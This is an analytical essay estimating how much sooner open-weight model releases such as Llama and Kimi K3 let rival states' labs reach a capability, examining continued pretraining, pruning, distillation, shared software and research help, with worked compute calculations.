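# How much sooner an open model release lets a rival state's AI labs reach a capability

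## What is being estimated, and the background it needs

Some AI developers publish their trained models for anyone to download, while others keep them on private servers and sell access. When a developer in one country publishes a model, labs in a rival country can download it too, and may reach a given capability sooner than they would have without it. How many months sooner matters to anyone deciding whether to publish, but people who have looked at the same history give very different answers.

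Most of the argument concerns the effect on China of Llama, a family of language models that the American company Meta began to release in February 2023. In one account, Llama launched China's AI industry. In *China just redefined the global AI race*, Marcus (2025) urged Congress to ask how pivotal Meta's decision to release Llama had been, and whether the United States would still lead if Meta had not done so. Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a long-standing critic of the AI companies, pointed to reports that DeepSeek, now one of China's best-known developers, started by retraining Llama. Analysts at MERICS, a German institute that studies China, wrote that many Chinese models used Llama's design and that Chinese companies would have found it much harder to build with Chinese technology alone.

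In the other account, Llama changed little. The Chinese company Zhipu published GLM-130B three months before ChatGPT appeared and about half a year before the first Llama. According to Tech Buzz China Insider, it was the first Chinese model that Western evaluators rated at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), partly supports both accounts. It says that many Chinese labs first built on Llama, but that the best Chinese models did not depend on American ones for long. Even if all of this is true, the number of months Llama saved Chinese labs is still unknown, because we can't observe what they would have done without it.

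### Weights, training and computation

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its weights, also called parameters, are billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares them to dials that an algorithm adjusts during training. Once training ends, the weights are a file. The file can be very large (Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters), but anyone who has it can copy it.

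Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers start with random weights and train the model on text, now trillions of tokens. At each step, an algorithm compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The resulting base model has learned a lot about language and many facts, but it mostly just continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, developers make it useful by training it on examples of good answers, on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and on mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. Further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples is called fine-tuning, and anyone who has the weights and some hardware can do it.

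Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. A model with 10 billion weights, pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, needs about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. Make the model ten times larger, give it ten times the text, and the bill grows a hundredfold. These operations run on specialised chips, which is why leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and why the United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

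The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Customers send requests through an app or a programming interface and get back only the output. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally treat their most advanced models this way. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, change it and train it further. People often call such models "open source", but Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code, such as the OLMo models from the American institute Ai2. Llama and the leading Chinese model families are open-weight but not open source in this sense. A lab that downloads one gets the result of another developer's pretraining, but not the full data and code behind it.

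### The Chinese developers

DeepSeek is a startup that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen family, which overtook Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Moonshot AI, a startup that Alibaba and Tencent helped fund, makes Kimi. Zhipu, which began at Tsinghua University and now operates as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. Baidu, the search company, long argued for closed models but published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025.

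The field is larger than these five. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful open models, including ByteDance, Tencent and MiniMax. Chinese developers have also overtaken Western ones in open weights. Two American releases narrowed the gap in October 2026. Without them, according to Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, more than twenty Chinese open models would have ranked above the best Western one. An estimate that was right for Llama in 2023 may therefore be badly wrong for an American release today.

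### Acceleration and lag

The quantity to estimate is a difference between two dates:

A = T(without) − T(with).

T(with) is the date a rival reaches some capability, given the release. T(without) is the date it would have reached the same capability if the developer had kept the weights private and nothing else had changed. The counterfactual acceleration, A, is T(without) minus T(with). Observers can see at most one of the two dates, and nearly all the difficulty of the subject lies in inferring the other.

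Suppose an American lab publishes a model in January and a Chinese lab matches it in June. The Chinese lab was already well on its way and would have got there in July without help. The lag, the time between one developer's reaching a level and another's matching it, is five months. The acceleration, how much sooner the release let the Chinese lab reach that level, is one month. If the Chinese lab were instead a beginner that would have needed twenty months from January on its own, the lag would still be five months, but the acceleration would be fifteen. Anyone who reads the lag off a chart of release dates and reports it as the acceleration will overstate the acceleration by a factor of five in the first case and understate it by a factor of three in the second.

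A is undefined until the person quoting it names a release, a capability and an actor. Marcus asked about Meta's decision to publish its models at all. Removing that decision from history is a much larger change than removing one release, such as Llama 2. Had Meta held back Llama 2 in July 2023, Chinese labs would still have had the first Llama, and the French company Mistral published its own 7-billion-weight model that September. The gains from single releases do not add up to the gain from all of them together, because each release can partly substitute for the others. A also depends on what "without the release" means, since a developer that withholds weights will usually still sell access to the model, and a rival can learn from a hosted model's answers.

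The capability and the actor also need to be defined carefully. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical study of release policy, defines the waiting time separately for each actor and each capability, because a model that can replace another for finding software vulnerabilities may not be able to replace it for carrying out an intrusion.

Commey's set-up also gives the definition a usable form. If the developer withholds the model, a rival obtains an adequate substitute after some uncertain time T, by whichever route comes first: its own work, theft, another lab's release. If the developer publishes, the rival needs a further period ℓ to put the weights to effective use. It then has the capability at T or at ℓ, whichever is earlier. Subtracting gives

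A = T − min(T, ℓ) = max(0, T − ℓ).

Commey's baseline assumption for sophisticated adversaries is an average T of about 1.05 years (12.6 months). If the rival could use the weights immediately, the average acceleration would be the full 12.6 months. Commey's model gives the rival the same chance of success in each month until it succeeds. With T distributed this way, a three-month delay in putting the weights to use lowers the average acceleration to about ten months, and a one-year delay lowers it to just under five.

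In this formula, A is never negative because a rival can ignore a release that doesn't help it. The general definition allows negative values, because a lab that builds on a foreign base model for two years may put off learning to pretrain its own and so reach later capabilities more slowly than it would have without the release.

### Four pairs that are easy to mix up

Two people can give the same number of months for the same release, capability and actor, and still mean different things by that number.

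A country reaches a capability when its first lab does, so a release can speed up a lab without speeding up its country. Suppose a leading Chinese lab will reach some level in month 8 without using the release, and a second-tier lab would have reached it in month 14. If the release brings the second lab forward to month 9, that lab gains five months and China gains none. If it brings the lab forward to month 6, the lab gains eight months and China gains two. Reports that a company built on Llama are therefore weak evidence about the national frontier unless the company was at or near it. They are still some evidence, because what a weaker lab learns from a foreign model may reach a stronger one. Researchers in China's tech centres publish a great deal and share knowledge easily, according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima carried.

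A head start also differs from a faster pace. If a release saves a lab three months of work once and leaves its speed unchanged, the lab reaches a goal three months early whether that goal was twelve or thirty-six months away. If the release instead makes the lab's research 10 per cent faster for good, the lab reaches a goal d months away d × 0.1/1.1 months early, which is about one month for the nearer goal and a little over three for the farther one. The faster pace saves more time than the head start only on goals more than thirty-three months away. A head start can also disappear if the lab's next step has to wait for a delivery of chips that arrives on the same day with or without the release.

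Using a model is different from developing better ones, as the best-known case of Chinese military interest in Llama illustrates. In the November 2024 Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang described a paper by six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, a version with 13 billion weights, on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They intended the resulting model, ChatBIT, to gather intelligence and answer questions relevant to operational decisions. Pomfret and Pang also found Llama in other Chinese work, including a paper on policing and one on electronic warfare from the state aircraft maker AVIC.

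All of this involves using an existing model. The ChatBIT researchers wrote that their model beat some others that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they had measured performance or whether anyone had put the model into service. Joelle Pineau, who was then a vice-president at Meta and so not a neutral judge, called their data "a drop in the ocean". A rough calculation supports her. If each of the 100,000 records ran to a thousand tokens, the whole set would hold 100 million tokens, which is one ten-thousandth of a trillion tokens of pretraining text. Fine-tuning on that scale can adapt a model to a task, but it doesn't teach anyone how to pretrain a stronger one. ChatBIT is therefore very weak evidence that Llama sped up the development of Chinese models.

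Even as a case of use, ChatBIT suggests a modest time saving. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, according to Fortune (2024), though the Reuters report gives February. DeepSeek published the weights of its V2 model in May 2024, a month before the ChatBIT paper. If V2 was the first Chinese model fit for the job, and the researchers had worked at the same pace with it, Llama saved them about ten months, or less if an earlier Chinese model would have been good enough.

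Finally, a lab can reach a capability long before its country can deploy it. After a model is trained, every user request still takes computation, so serving millions of users requires many chips. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had outrun its computing capacity, Krywko reported. Lower spending in China lengthens the delay between reaching a capability and deploying it. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment in 2025 alone, according to Brookings, a Washington research institute. A foreign lab's weights can give some Chinese organisation a model of a given strength sooner. They do much less to speed up its use at scale by Chinese firms and ministries, though a smaller or more efficient model helps somewhat.

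### Why the number matters

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible because users who have downloaded the weights can copy, alter and share them out of the developer's sight. Licences are a weak substitute for control. Meta's terms forbade military use, but this did not stop the ChatBIT researchers. Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised. The estimate therefore has to come before the decision to release.

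The time a release would save a rival state's labs has to be weighed against the benefits of publishing, which the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) groups under outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and a broader spread of power. A government might well decide that these benefits don't justify a release that would save those labs a year, but if it would save them only three weeks, withholding the model mainly hurts everybody else. Commey argues that restriction delays only those who lack another route, and that a well-funded competitor usually has several. The estimate also matters to the proposal to ban open models outright. Marcus, in *China has all but caught up*, listed a ban among Washington's options in July 2026 but thought it hopeless because the models are already out.

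Chip export controls work by making computation scarce in China, but published weights give Chinese labs the result of a large computation without any chips. A lab that starts from those weights can skip a pretraining run that it might have lacked the hardware to perform. It still needs chips to train the model further and to serve it, so the weights are at best a partial way around the controls. How far they get around the controls depends on A. If American releases since 2022 have saved the leading Chinese labs many months, American companies gave away part of what their government was trying to withhold. If the releases saved little time, those labs' progress under the controls must have other causes. Marcus suggested in 2025 that the labs had learned to do more with fewer chips because chips were scarce.

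## What a rival gains by reusing the weights and outputs

A rival lab that downloads a model can keep training it, shrink it, fine-tune it for a task, or train a different model on its outputs. Each of these saves computation, and the amount saved depends mainly on how much the model the lab wants differs from the one it downloaded.

### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining is large-scale training that starts from an existing model's weights instead of from random values. Chinese developers had a reason to try it in early 2023, because the first Llama was strong in English and poor in Chinese. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (Cui, Yang and Yao, 2023) describes an early attempt in enough detail to follow each step.

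Cui and colleagues first expanded Llama's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens the model can read and write. The original list had 32,000 tokens, including fewer than a thousand Chinese characters. Llama split every other Chinese character into three or four separate bytes, which made Chinese text long and slow to process. The team built a list of 20,000 Chinese tokens and merged it with Llama's, which gave 49,953 tokens after removing duplicates. This shortened one sample sentence of 28 characters from 35 tokens to 16.

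Each token has one row of weights at the model's input and another at its output. The researchers added rows for the new tokens, kept Llama's other weights, and trained the result on Chinese text. To save computation, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Where a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, LoRA computes Wx + BAx, and only the thin matrices B and A change during training. The trained parts, including the token rows, made up 2 to 6 per cent of the model.

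The basic versions were trained on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text and the "Plus" versions on 120, using at most 48 Nvidia A40 chips. A Chinese character takes three bytes, so 20 gigabytes is about 6.7 billion characters, or some 4 billion tokens if the sample sentence's ratio of characters to tokens is typical. Meta's training set for Llama had about 1.4 trillion tokens, so the basic run added roughly 0.3 per cent and the Plus run less than 2 per cent.

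This small amount of training improved the model modestly. On C-Eval, a multiple-choice exam in Chinese on which guessing scores 25, the 13-billion-weight Llama's score rose from 29.6 to 33.7, and training on six times as much text did not raise it further. Reasoning ability seems to have come mostly from the original weights. A fine-tuned 33-billion-weight version trained on only the smaller set of Chinese text scored 84.5 out of 100 on numerical reasoning, against 61.5 for a 13-billion-weight version trained on the larger set, though the 33-billion-weight version was worse at writing letters and articles. Cui and colleagues suggested that the larger model may have got its coding and reasoning abilities from Llama, since those abilities depend little on language.

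Three researchers with a few dozen chips fine-tuned Llama, and their two best models scored 41.6 and 41.5 on C-Eval in June 2023. Llama's weights had let them come close to Zhipu's GLM-130B, a Chinese model four times as large as theirs, which scored 44.0. But GLM-130B came out before Llama, and InternLM, a closed Chinese model, scored 62.7. On this test, at least, the weights gave China no capability it did not already have.

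The same method helped more where local developers were weaker. Swallow, a family of Llama 2 models further pretrained on Japanese text, scored 8.4 to 17.4 points above Japanese models trained from scratch, according to *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024). The competing models came from other developers with different budgets, so the starting weights may not explain the whole gap. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports substantial gains in Portuguese from giving a strong multilingual model a modest amount of extra training.

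Most of the benefit of further training comes early. Swallow improved most in its first 20 billion tokens, though it was still improving at 100 billion. In *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024), 100 billion tokens of continued pretraining raised a model's average accuracy from 48.9 to 55.0, and the next 900 billion raised it only to 56.8.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

The released model may be too large for a rival's chips or customers. The rival can then prune it, which means removing part of the trained network and retraining what is left. It can drop whole layers, make each layer narrower, or set individual weights to zero. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) cut Llama 3.1 from 8 billion weights to 4 billion, and a Mistral model from 12 billion to 8 billion, with far fewer training tokens than training from scratch would have needed.

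The best measurement of the saving comes from Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*. They removed about half of Llama 3.1 8B and retrained the rest on up to 500 billion tokens. They also trained networks of the same shape from random weights on the same data. When they pruned by narrowing the layers, the average scores on eight standard tests were as follows.

| Training tokens | From random weights | From Meta's weights, pruned |
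|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 55.5 | 68.6 |
| 50 billion | 59.0 | 70.1 |
| 250 billion | 67.4 | 71.1 |
| 500 billion | 68.5 | 72.1 |

A model pruned from Meta's weights matched one trained from a random start on 500 billion tokens after only 30 billion, a saving of 94 per cent. In predicting unseen text, it caught up somewhere between 30 and 50 billion tokens, a saving of at least 90 per cent. A model pruned by dropping whole layers needed more training, somewhere between 50 and 250 billion tokens, to match the 500-billion-token run, a saving of 50 to 90 per cent.

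The head start also shrinks as more of the parent model's weights are removed. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues pretrained the parent model themselves, then dropped enough layers to remove 81 per cent of its weights. What remained had no advantage over a random start.

In another comparison, Xu and colleagues gave the from-scratch model extra tokens equal to those used to pretrain the parent. Neither dropping layers nor narrowing them as in the table then beat training from scratch. This comparison is the right one for a developer that has to pay for the parent model. A rival can download an openly released parent for free, so the comparison in the table is the relevant one for it.

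Fine-tuning is the cheapest kind of reuse, and a lab that only wants a working product can use it instead of doing its own pretraining run. It produced the largest jump in the Chinese Llama project. The 13-billion-weight Plus model rose from 33.3 to 41.5 on C-Eval after Cui and colleagues trained it on 4.3 million examples of instructions and answers, some collected from ChatGPT. Much of that gain probably came from teaching the model to answer in the required form, since training on extra Chinese text had earlier barely changed the score. As with ChatBIT, the lab gets a usable model sooner but not a stronger base model.

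### From computation to days

The rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D converts such percentages into time. Take a model with 34 billion weights and 3 trillion training tokens, roughly the specification of Yi-34B, a Chinese model from late 2023:

C ≈ 6 × (34 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.1 × 10²³ operations.

Nvidia's A100, a standard training chip of that period, can perform 312 trillion operations a second. A large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that rate. A thousand A100s would perform about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and finish the run in 57 days. If reuse removes 90 per cent of the computation, the run takes about six days and the lab saves about 51 days.

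In general,

days saved = r × C / (86,400 × n × p × u),

where r is the share of computation that reuse removes, n the number of chips, p the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and u the fraction of that speed the run achieves. There are 86,400 seconds in a day. The result is as sensitive to the number of chips as to the share removed. A lab with 4,000 A100s would save 13 days on the same model, and a lab with 250 would save almost seven months. Published weights are therefore worth most, in calendar time, to the labs that export controls hurt most.

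The formula counts only the time that chips spend on one successful run. Labs collect data and build their post-training during the run, and if that work takes 40 days anyway, finishing the run 51 days sooner makes the model ready only 17 days sooner. On the other hand, an inexperienced lab might need several attempts at pretraining, and working weights would also spare it the failed ones.

### Why a lab at the frontier saves less

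The 51-day figure applies to a lab that wants a model about as good as the one it downloaded. If the lab wants a model that takes ten times as much computation to train, the released model supplies at most a tenth of that computation, and reuse can't save more than that. On 10,000 A100s, the larger run would take 57 days, of which the lab could save fewer than six. A lab that is already ahead of the release has no reason to start from it.

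Even that tenth is hard to get, because the weights fit only a network of the same shape. A lab that wants more layers, wider ones or a new design can't load them directly. Pruning can adapt the weights to a smaller model, but that model tends to perform worse than the original. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the half-size Llama with dropped layers averaged 69.2 after 500 billion tokens of retraining, against 74.0 for the full model.

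With a long enough training run, starting from released weights can also produce a worse model than starting from scratch. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, trained models with 2 billion weights in eight languages, both from scratch and from a checkpoint already trained on many languages. The models that started from the checkpoint were better at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Longpre and colleagues do not explain why the number differs between languages, and they note that a better-trained checkpoint would change it.

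They also estimate that the computation needed to reach the crossover grows as N^1.65, where N is the number of weights. Extrapolating to 34 billion weights, far beyond anything they tested, gives a crossover at roughly 0.9 to 1.8 trillion tokens. By that estimate, a lab planning to train on 3 trillion tokens would do better to start from scratch. The crossover for Llama was probably higher, because Llama was a much stronger starting point than their checkpoint. Still, the 90 per cent saving is most plausible for a lab that will stop training early, which leading labs usually don't do.

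The lab also inherits the model's defects. To extend Llama's vocabulary, Cui and colleagues had to train new rows for nearly 18,000 tokens. Gaps in the original training text remain until the lab fills them, and a lab without that text may not know where they are. New training can also erase old abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Partly to prevent this, Xu and colleagues tested several learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights.

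### Distillation from open weights

A lab can use the released model as a teacher even if its own model has a different design. In this method, called distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The simplest version works with any teacher that returns text. The lab collects questions, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student to predict those answers token by token.

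Open weights make a richer method possible. Before it produces each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It might give 70 per cent to one word, 20 per cent to a second and the rest to thousands of others. The finished text contains only the word that came out. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can record all the probabilities and train the student to match them, by minimising

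L = Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) × log( pₜ(v) / qₜ(v) ),

where pₜ(v) is the teacher's probability for token v at position t and qₜ(v) is the student's. L is zero when the two agree everywhere. In this form the method needs a student with the same vocabulary as the teacher. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert pointed out that this original, technical kind of distillation isn't possible through hosted models, because their providers don't expose the necessary information.

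A downloaded teacher has practical advantages too. Closed providers often hide a reasoning model's step-by-step working, which is the most useful part of its output for training, but a lab with the weights can read all of it. No provider limits the number of questions, closes accounts or sees what the lab is collecting. The lab can also alter the teacher. Before distilling, Sreenivas and colleagues briefly fine-tuned their teacher models on the distillation text so that the teachers' predictions suited it better.

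One drawback of using an open model as a teacher is that the lab has to run it on its own chips. A hosted model runs on the provider's chips, which appeals to a lab that is short of them. But generating examples takes little compute compared with pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that creating the model's fine-tuning data took about 5,000 chip-hours, or about ten hours on the 512 chips DeepSeek used to train R1.

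### How much distillation helps

The clearest measurement comes from DeepSeek, which generated 800,000 examples with R1 and used them to fine-tune six smaller open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from the Llama family. It trained each model on the examples two or three times and did no further training. The scores below are percentages on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (a programming test).

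| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
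| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The students beat GPT-4o in mathematics mostly because they are a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering, which GPT-4o did not do. The comparison between the two 32-billion-weight Qwens is more informative, because both started from the same base. DeepSeek trained one of them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The training ran for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or over five million attempts. The other, distilled from R1, beat it by 25.6 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench. It also came fairly close to R1, which scored 79.8 on AIME.

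Training the student took little compute. Three passes through the 800,000 examples would have taken the thousand A100s of the earlier example about a day and a half, even if every example had been the maximum 32,768 tokens long.

Mistral ran a similar comparison and found a much smaller difference. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares the two results. Averaged over several tests, DeepSeek's distilled model scored 71.55, against 58.45 for a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored 60.71 when it learned from the company's larger reasoning model and 58.91 when it did not. The companies used different teachers, students and tests, and these results don't show which of those differences caused the gap. Using DeepSeek's 13-point gain to predict the effect of a new release could overstate it by a factor of seven.

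Points on a test also don't convert directly into months. On 512 chips, DeepSeek's main reinforcement-learning runs took about 198 hours for R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, and about 80 hours for R1 itself, less than twelve days in total. A rival that distilled from R1 would have avoided about that much computation, as well as some of the research behind the training method, which the twelve days don't include.

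By August 2026 Lambert thought the uplift from distillation was falling. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he wrote that it helps mainly in early post-training, when labs fine-tune on about a million questions with good answers. That stage used to account for more of a model's final performance. Labs now get more from reinforcement learning, where a model has to learn from its own attempts and another model's answers can't replace them. Lambert expects distillation to help most when a lab enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics, but even then much work remains after the first fine-tuning. This is an experienced developer's judgement, presented without new measurements, but it fits what is known about how labs now train their models.

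The strongest available model is often not the best teacher. According to Lambert, two leading open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, had great difficulty updating their methods to use the strongest models, and the best teacher was often a smaller model that nobody expected. He has also described many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. One plausible reason is that a very capable model leaves out steps that a weaker one needs. A new release's leaderboard rank is therefore a poor guide to what it adds as a teacher, and the release may add nothing if an older open model teaches just as well.

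But open weights may matter more for a newer technique, on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own answer, and the teacher model assigns a probability to each token the student chose, which corrects the mistakes the student actually makes. Lambert reports that post-training increasingly depends on versions with several teachers. A lab can use any open model with a compatible vocabulary as a teacher, but not a closed model that returns only finished text.

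## What a rival learns from a release, and what research it can do with it

A lab can gain from a release without reusing the weights in its own models or training them on text the released model produced. Its engineers can copy the design, use the software written for it, treat the release as proof that an approach works, or have the model do some of their research. These gains are hard to detect afterwards. A frontier lab saves little by reusing weights, so it may gain more in these other ways.

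### Design choices and training settings

Open weights come with a configuration file, which lists the settings that software needs to load the model, such as the number of layers and their width. Many developers also publish a technical report on how they trained the model.

*Kimi K3 Open Day* (Moonshot AI, 2026) describes a wide-ranging report on Kimi K3. K3 has 896 groups of weights, called experts, and uses 16 of them on any one token, so each token passes through about 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights. For attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier text, K3 mixes two designs in a ratio of three to one. To find a good ratio itself, a lab would have to train a series of small models and compare them. Moonshot also published ablations, experiments in which researchers change or remove one part of a model to see what it contributes.

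Some of the detail concerns hardware. *Understanding Kimi K3's Pretraining* (Tencent Tech, 2026) explains how Moonshot's software handles the intermediate results of training, which can overflow a chip's memory. The software either keeps each result on the chip, moves it to ordinary memory, compresses it, or discards it and computes it again later. This knowledge is most useful to a lab that can't buy the newest chips.

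Moonshot says that its changes made K3's training 2.5 times as efficient as the previous generation's. A lab that started at Moonshot's earlier efficiency and could copy the whole improvement would need only 40 per cent as much computation for the same result. In the earlier example of a 57-day run on 10,000 A100s, that would save 34 days, while reusing weights would save less than six. A better method also saves a share of the computation in every later run, however large.

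Few rivals would get the full 2.5, because many already use similar methods and some of K3's were public before the release. Most of the gain also comes from the report rather than the weights, and a developer can publish either without the other. An estimate of what the weights contribute should therefore count only the exact configuration and the chance to check that the design works.

According to Tencent Tech, Moonshot did not disclose the number or type of chips it used, how many tokens it trained on, or how many chip-hours the run took. A rival can't work out the training budget without those figures. The rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D estimates the operations needed for training (C) from the number of weights in use (N) and the number of training tokens (D). K3 has 104 billion weights in use, so training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and training it on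 45 trillion would take about 2.8 × 10²⁵. Developers also usually keep their training data private and rarely describe failed experiments.

How much the missing parts matter is disputed. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the software company Databricks, thinks open releases save much duplicated work. Kevin Xu (2025) sets out the argument in *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*: when labs publish, everyone can see which problems are solved and which remain, whereas the closed American labs do more or less the same thing in parallel.

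The Chinese company 01.AI attributes more of a model's performance to what nobody publishes. Its Yi models, released in November 2023, have the same architecture as Llama, but 01.AI trained them from random weights. The models' page, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, credits Llama with reducing the effort of building from scratch. 01.AI adds there that because most open models share this architecture, performance depends on the data, the training process and the infrastructure. The company had an interest in stressing its own contribution, but its results support the point. Yi-34B ranked above the 70-billion-weight Llama on a leading English leaderboard and on C-Eval, with the same architecture and about half the weights. Llama's architecture itself consisted partly of ideas that others had already published.

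A closed lab's behaviour suggests that the unpublished know-how is valuable. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examine its internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute use. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies have many reasons for secrecy, and the removal doesn't show how many weeks such information would save a rival. Open-weight developers also tend to leave out this kind of information.

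### Shared software

To run a new model design fast enough to be useful, engineers have to write kernels, small programs that carry out the model's basic operations on a particular chip, and add support for the design to a serving engine, which handles many requests at once. A lab that copies a design these tools already support can use them from the first day. Moonshot reused DeepSeek-V3's architecture in an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, to save redevelopment work.

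A model with a new design, such as K3, can take a lot of work to serve. Serving engines normally store the results of processing text that many requests share, such as a long set of instructions, to avoid processing it again. The usual method doesn't suit K3, whose attention design compresses earlier text into a running summary. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that the developers of this widely used open-source engine had to write new kernels and a new cache. Moonshot contributed code for the cache.

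Much of this work was already done when Moonshot released the weights. *The Minimum Ticket for Kimi K3 Is 2 Million* (Zhang, 2026) lists vLLM, five foreign hosting companies and Huawei's Ascend chips as supporting K3 on the first day. A lab that now copies K3's design can build on all of this work, and a Chinese lab gets a design that already runs on Chinese hardware.

Moonshot published some of its training software too. One component, MoonEP, moves data between chips when a model's experts are on different chips. Another, FlashKDA, processes prompts 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as the standard code on Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market under American export rules. Such tools mostly save engineering time, perhaps weeks for a small team and less for a large one. They can also save computation if a lab would otherwise have used slower code.

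### Proof that something is possible

Before a lab commits thousands of chips to a method, it has to judge whether the method will work. Another lab's success is evidence that it will, and managers may then move people and money to it.

The best-known case in China followed DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025, a week before the Chinese New Year holiday. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, later said that the company's AI team had cancelled its travel plans and slept at the office until it had a competitive model. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 Max on 28 January, the eve of the holiday. Kevin Xu points out that this timing fits Tsai's account.

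Alibaba launched Qwen 2.5 Max eight days after R1 appeared. That is far too short a time to pretrain a large model, so most of the work must already have been finished. DeepSeek's success changed Alibaba's priorities and may have brought the launch forward by a couple of weeks. An American release could have the same effect, but this episode isn't evidence of that, because R1 was also Chinese.

A lab can learn that a capability is possible without having a model's weights. Kevin Xu credits ChatGPT, whose weights were closed, with alerting everyone to the potential of language models. If a developer keeps its weights private but sells access, rivals still see what the model can do. Releasing the weights also reveals the model's size and design, which help rivals judge whether they could afford to build something similar.

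A similar model that appears soon after a release may be parallel work rather than imitation. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion weights, within days of K3's launch, which was too soon to have trained it in response. Tencent Tech wrote that training at this scale was no longer a question of whether it could be done, but Nvidia had already run training steps for a model with a trillion weights on 3,072 A100s in 2021. K3 mainly showed that a company with limited computing power could train such a model efficiently. For another Chinese lab, that is more useful than learning that an American lab with many times as many chips had succeeded.

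### The released model as research labour

A capable model can help build its successor. It can write training code, monitor training runs for faults, set up experiments and generate problems with checkable answers for later models to train on. A rival lab gains from this help even if its next model has nothing in common with the released one.

Moonshot reports that K3 optimised four kernels in 24 hours (Lü, 2026, *Kimi K3's Deployment Moves Beyond Nvidia*). It cut the running time of one from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds and of two others by 55 and 74 per cent, about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did. Moonshot also reports that K3 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, which outperformed standard tools on one Nvidia chip. Anyone who downloads K3 can use it for the same kind of work.

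Larger-scale evidence comes from American labs that use their own closed models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, finish the research work its staff give them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), success without human help rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the rise may come from staff learning which tasks to delegate.

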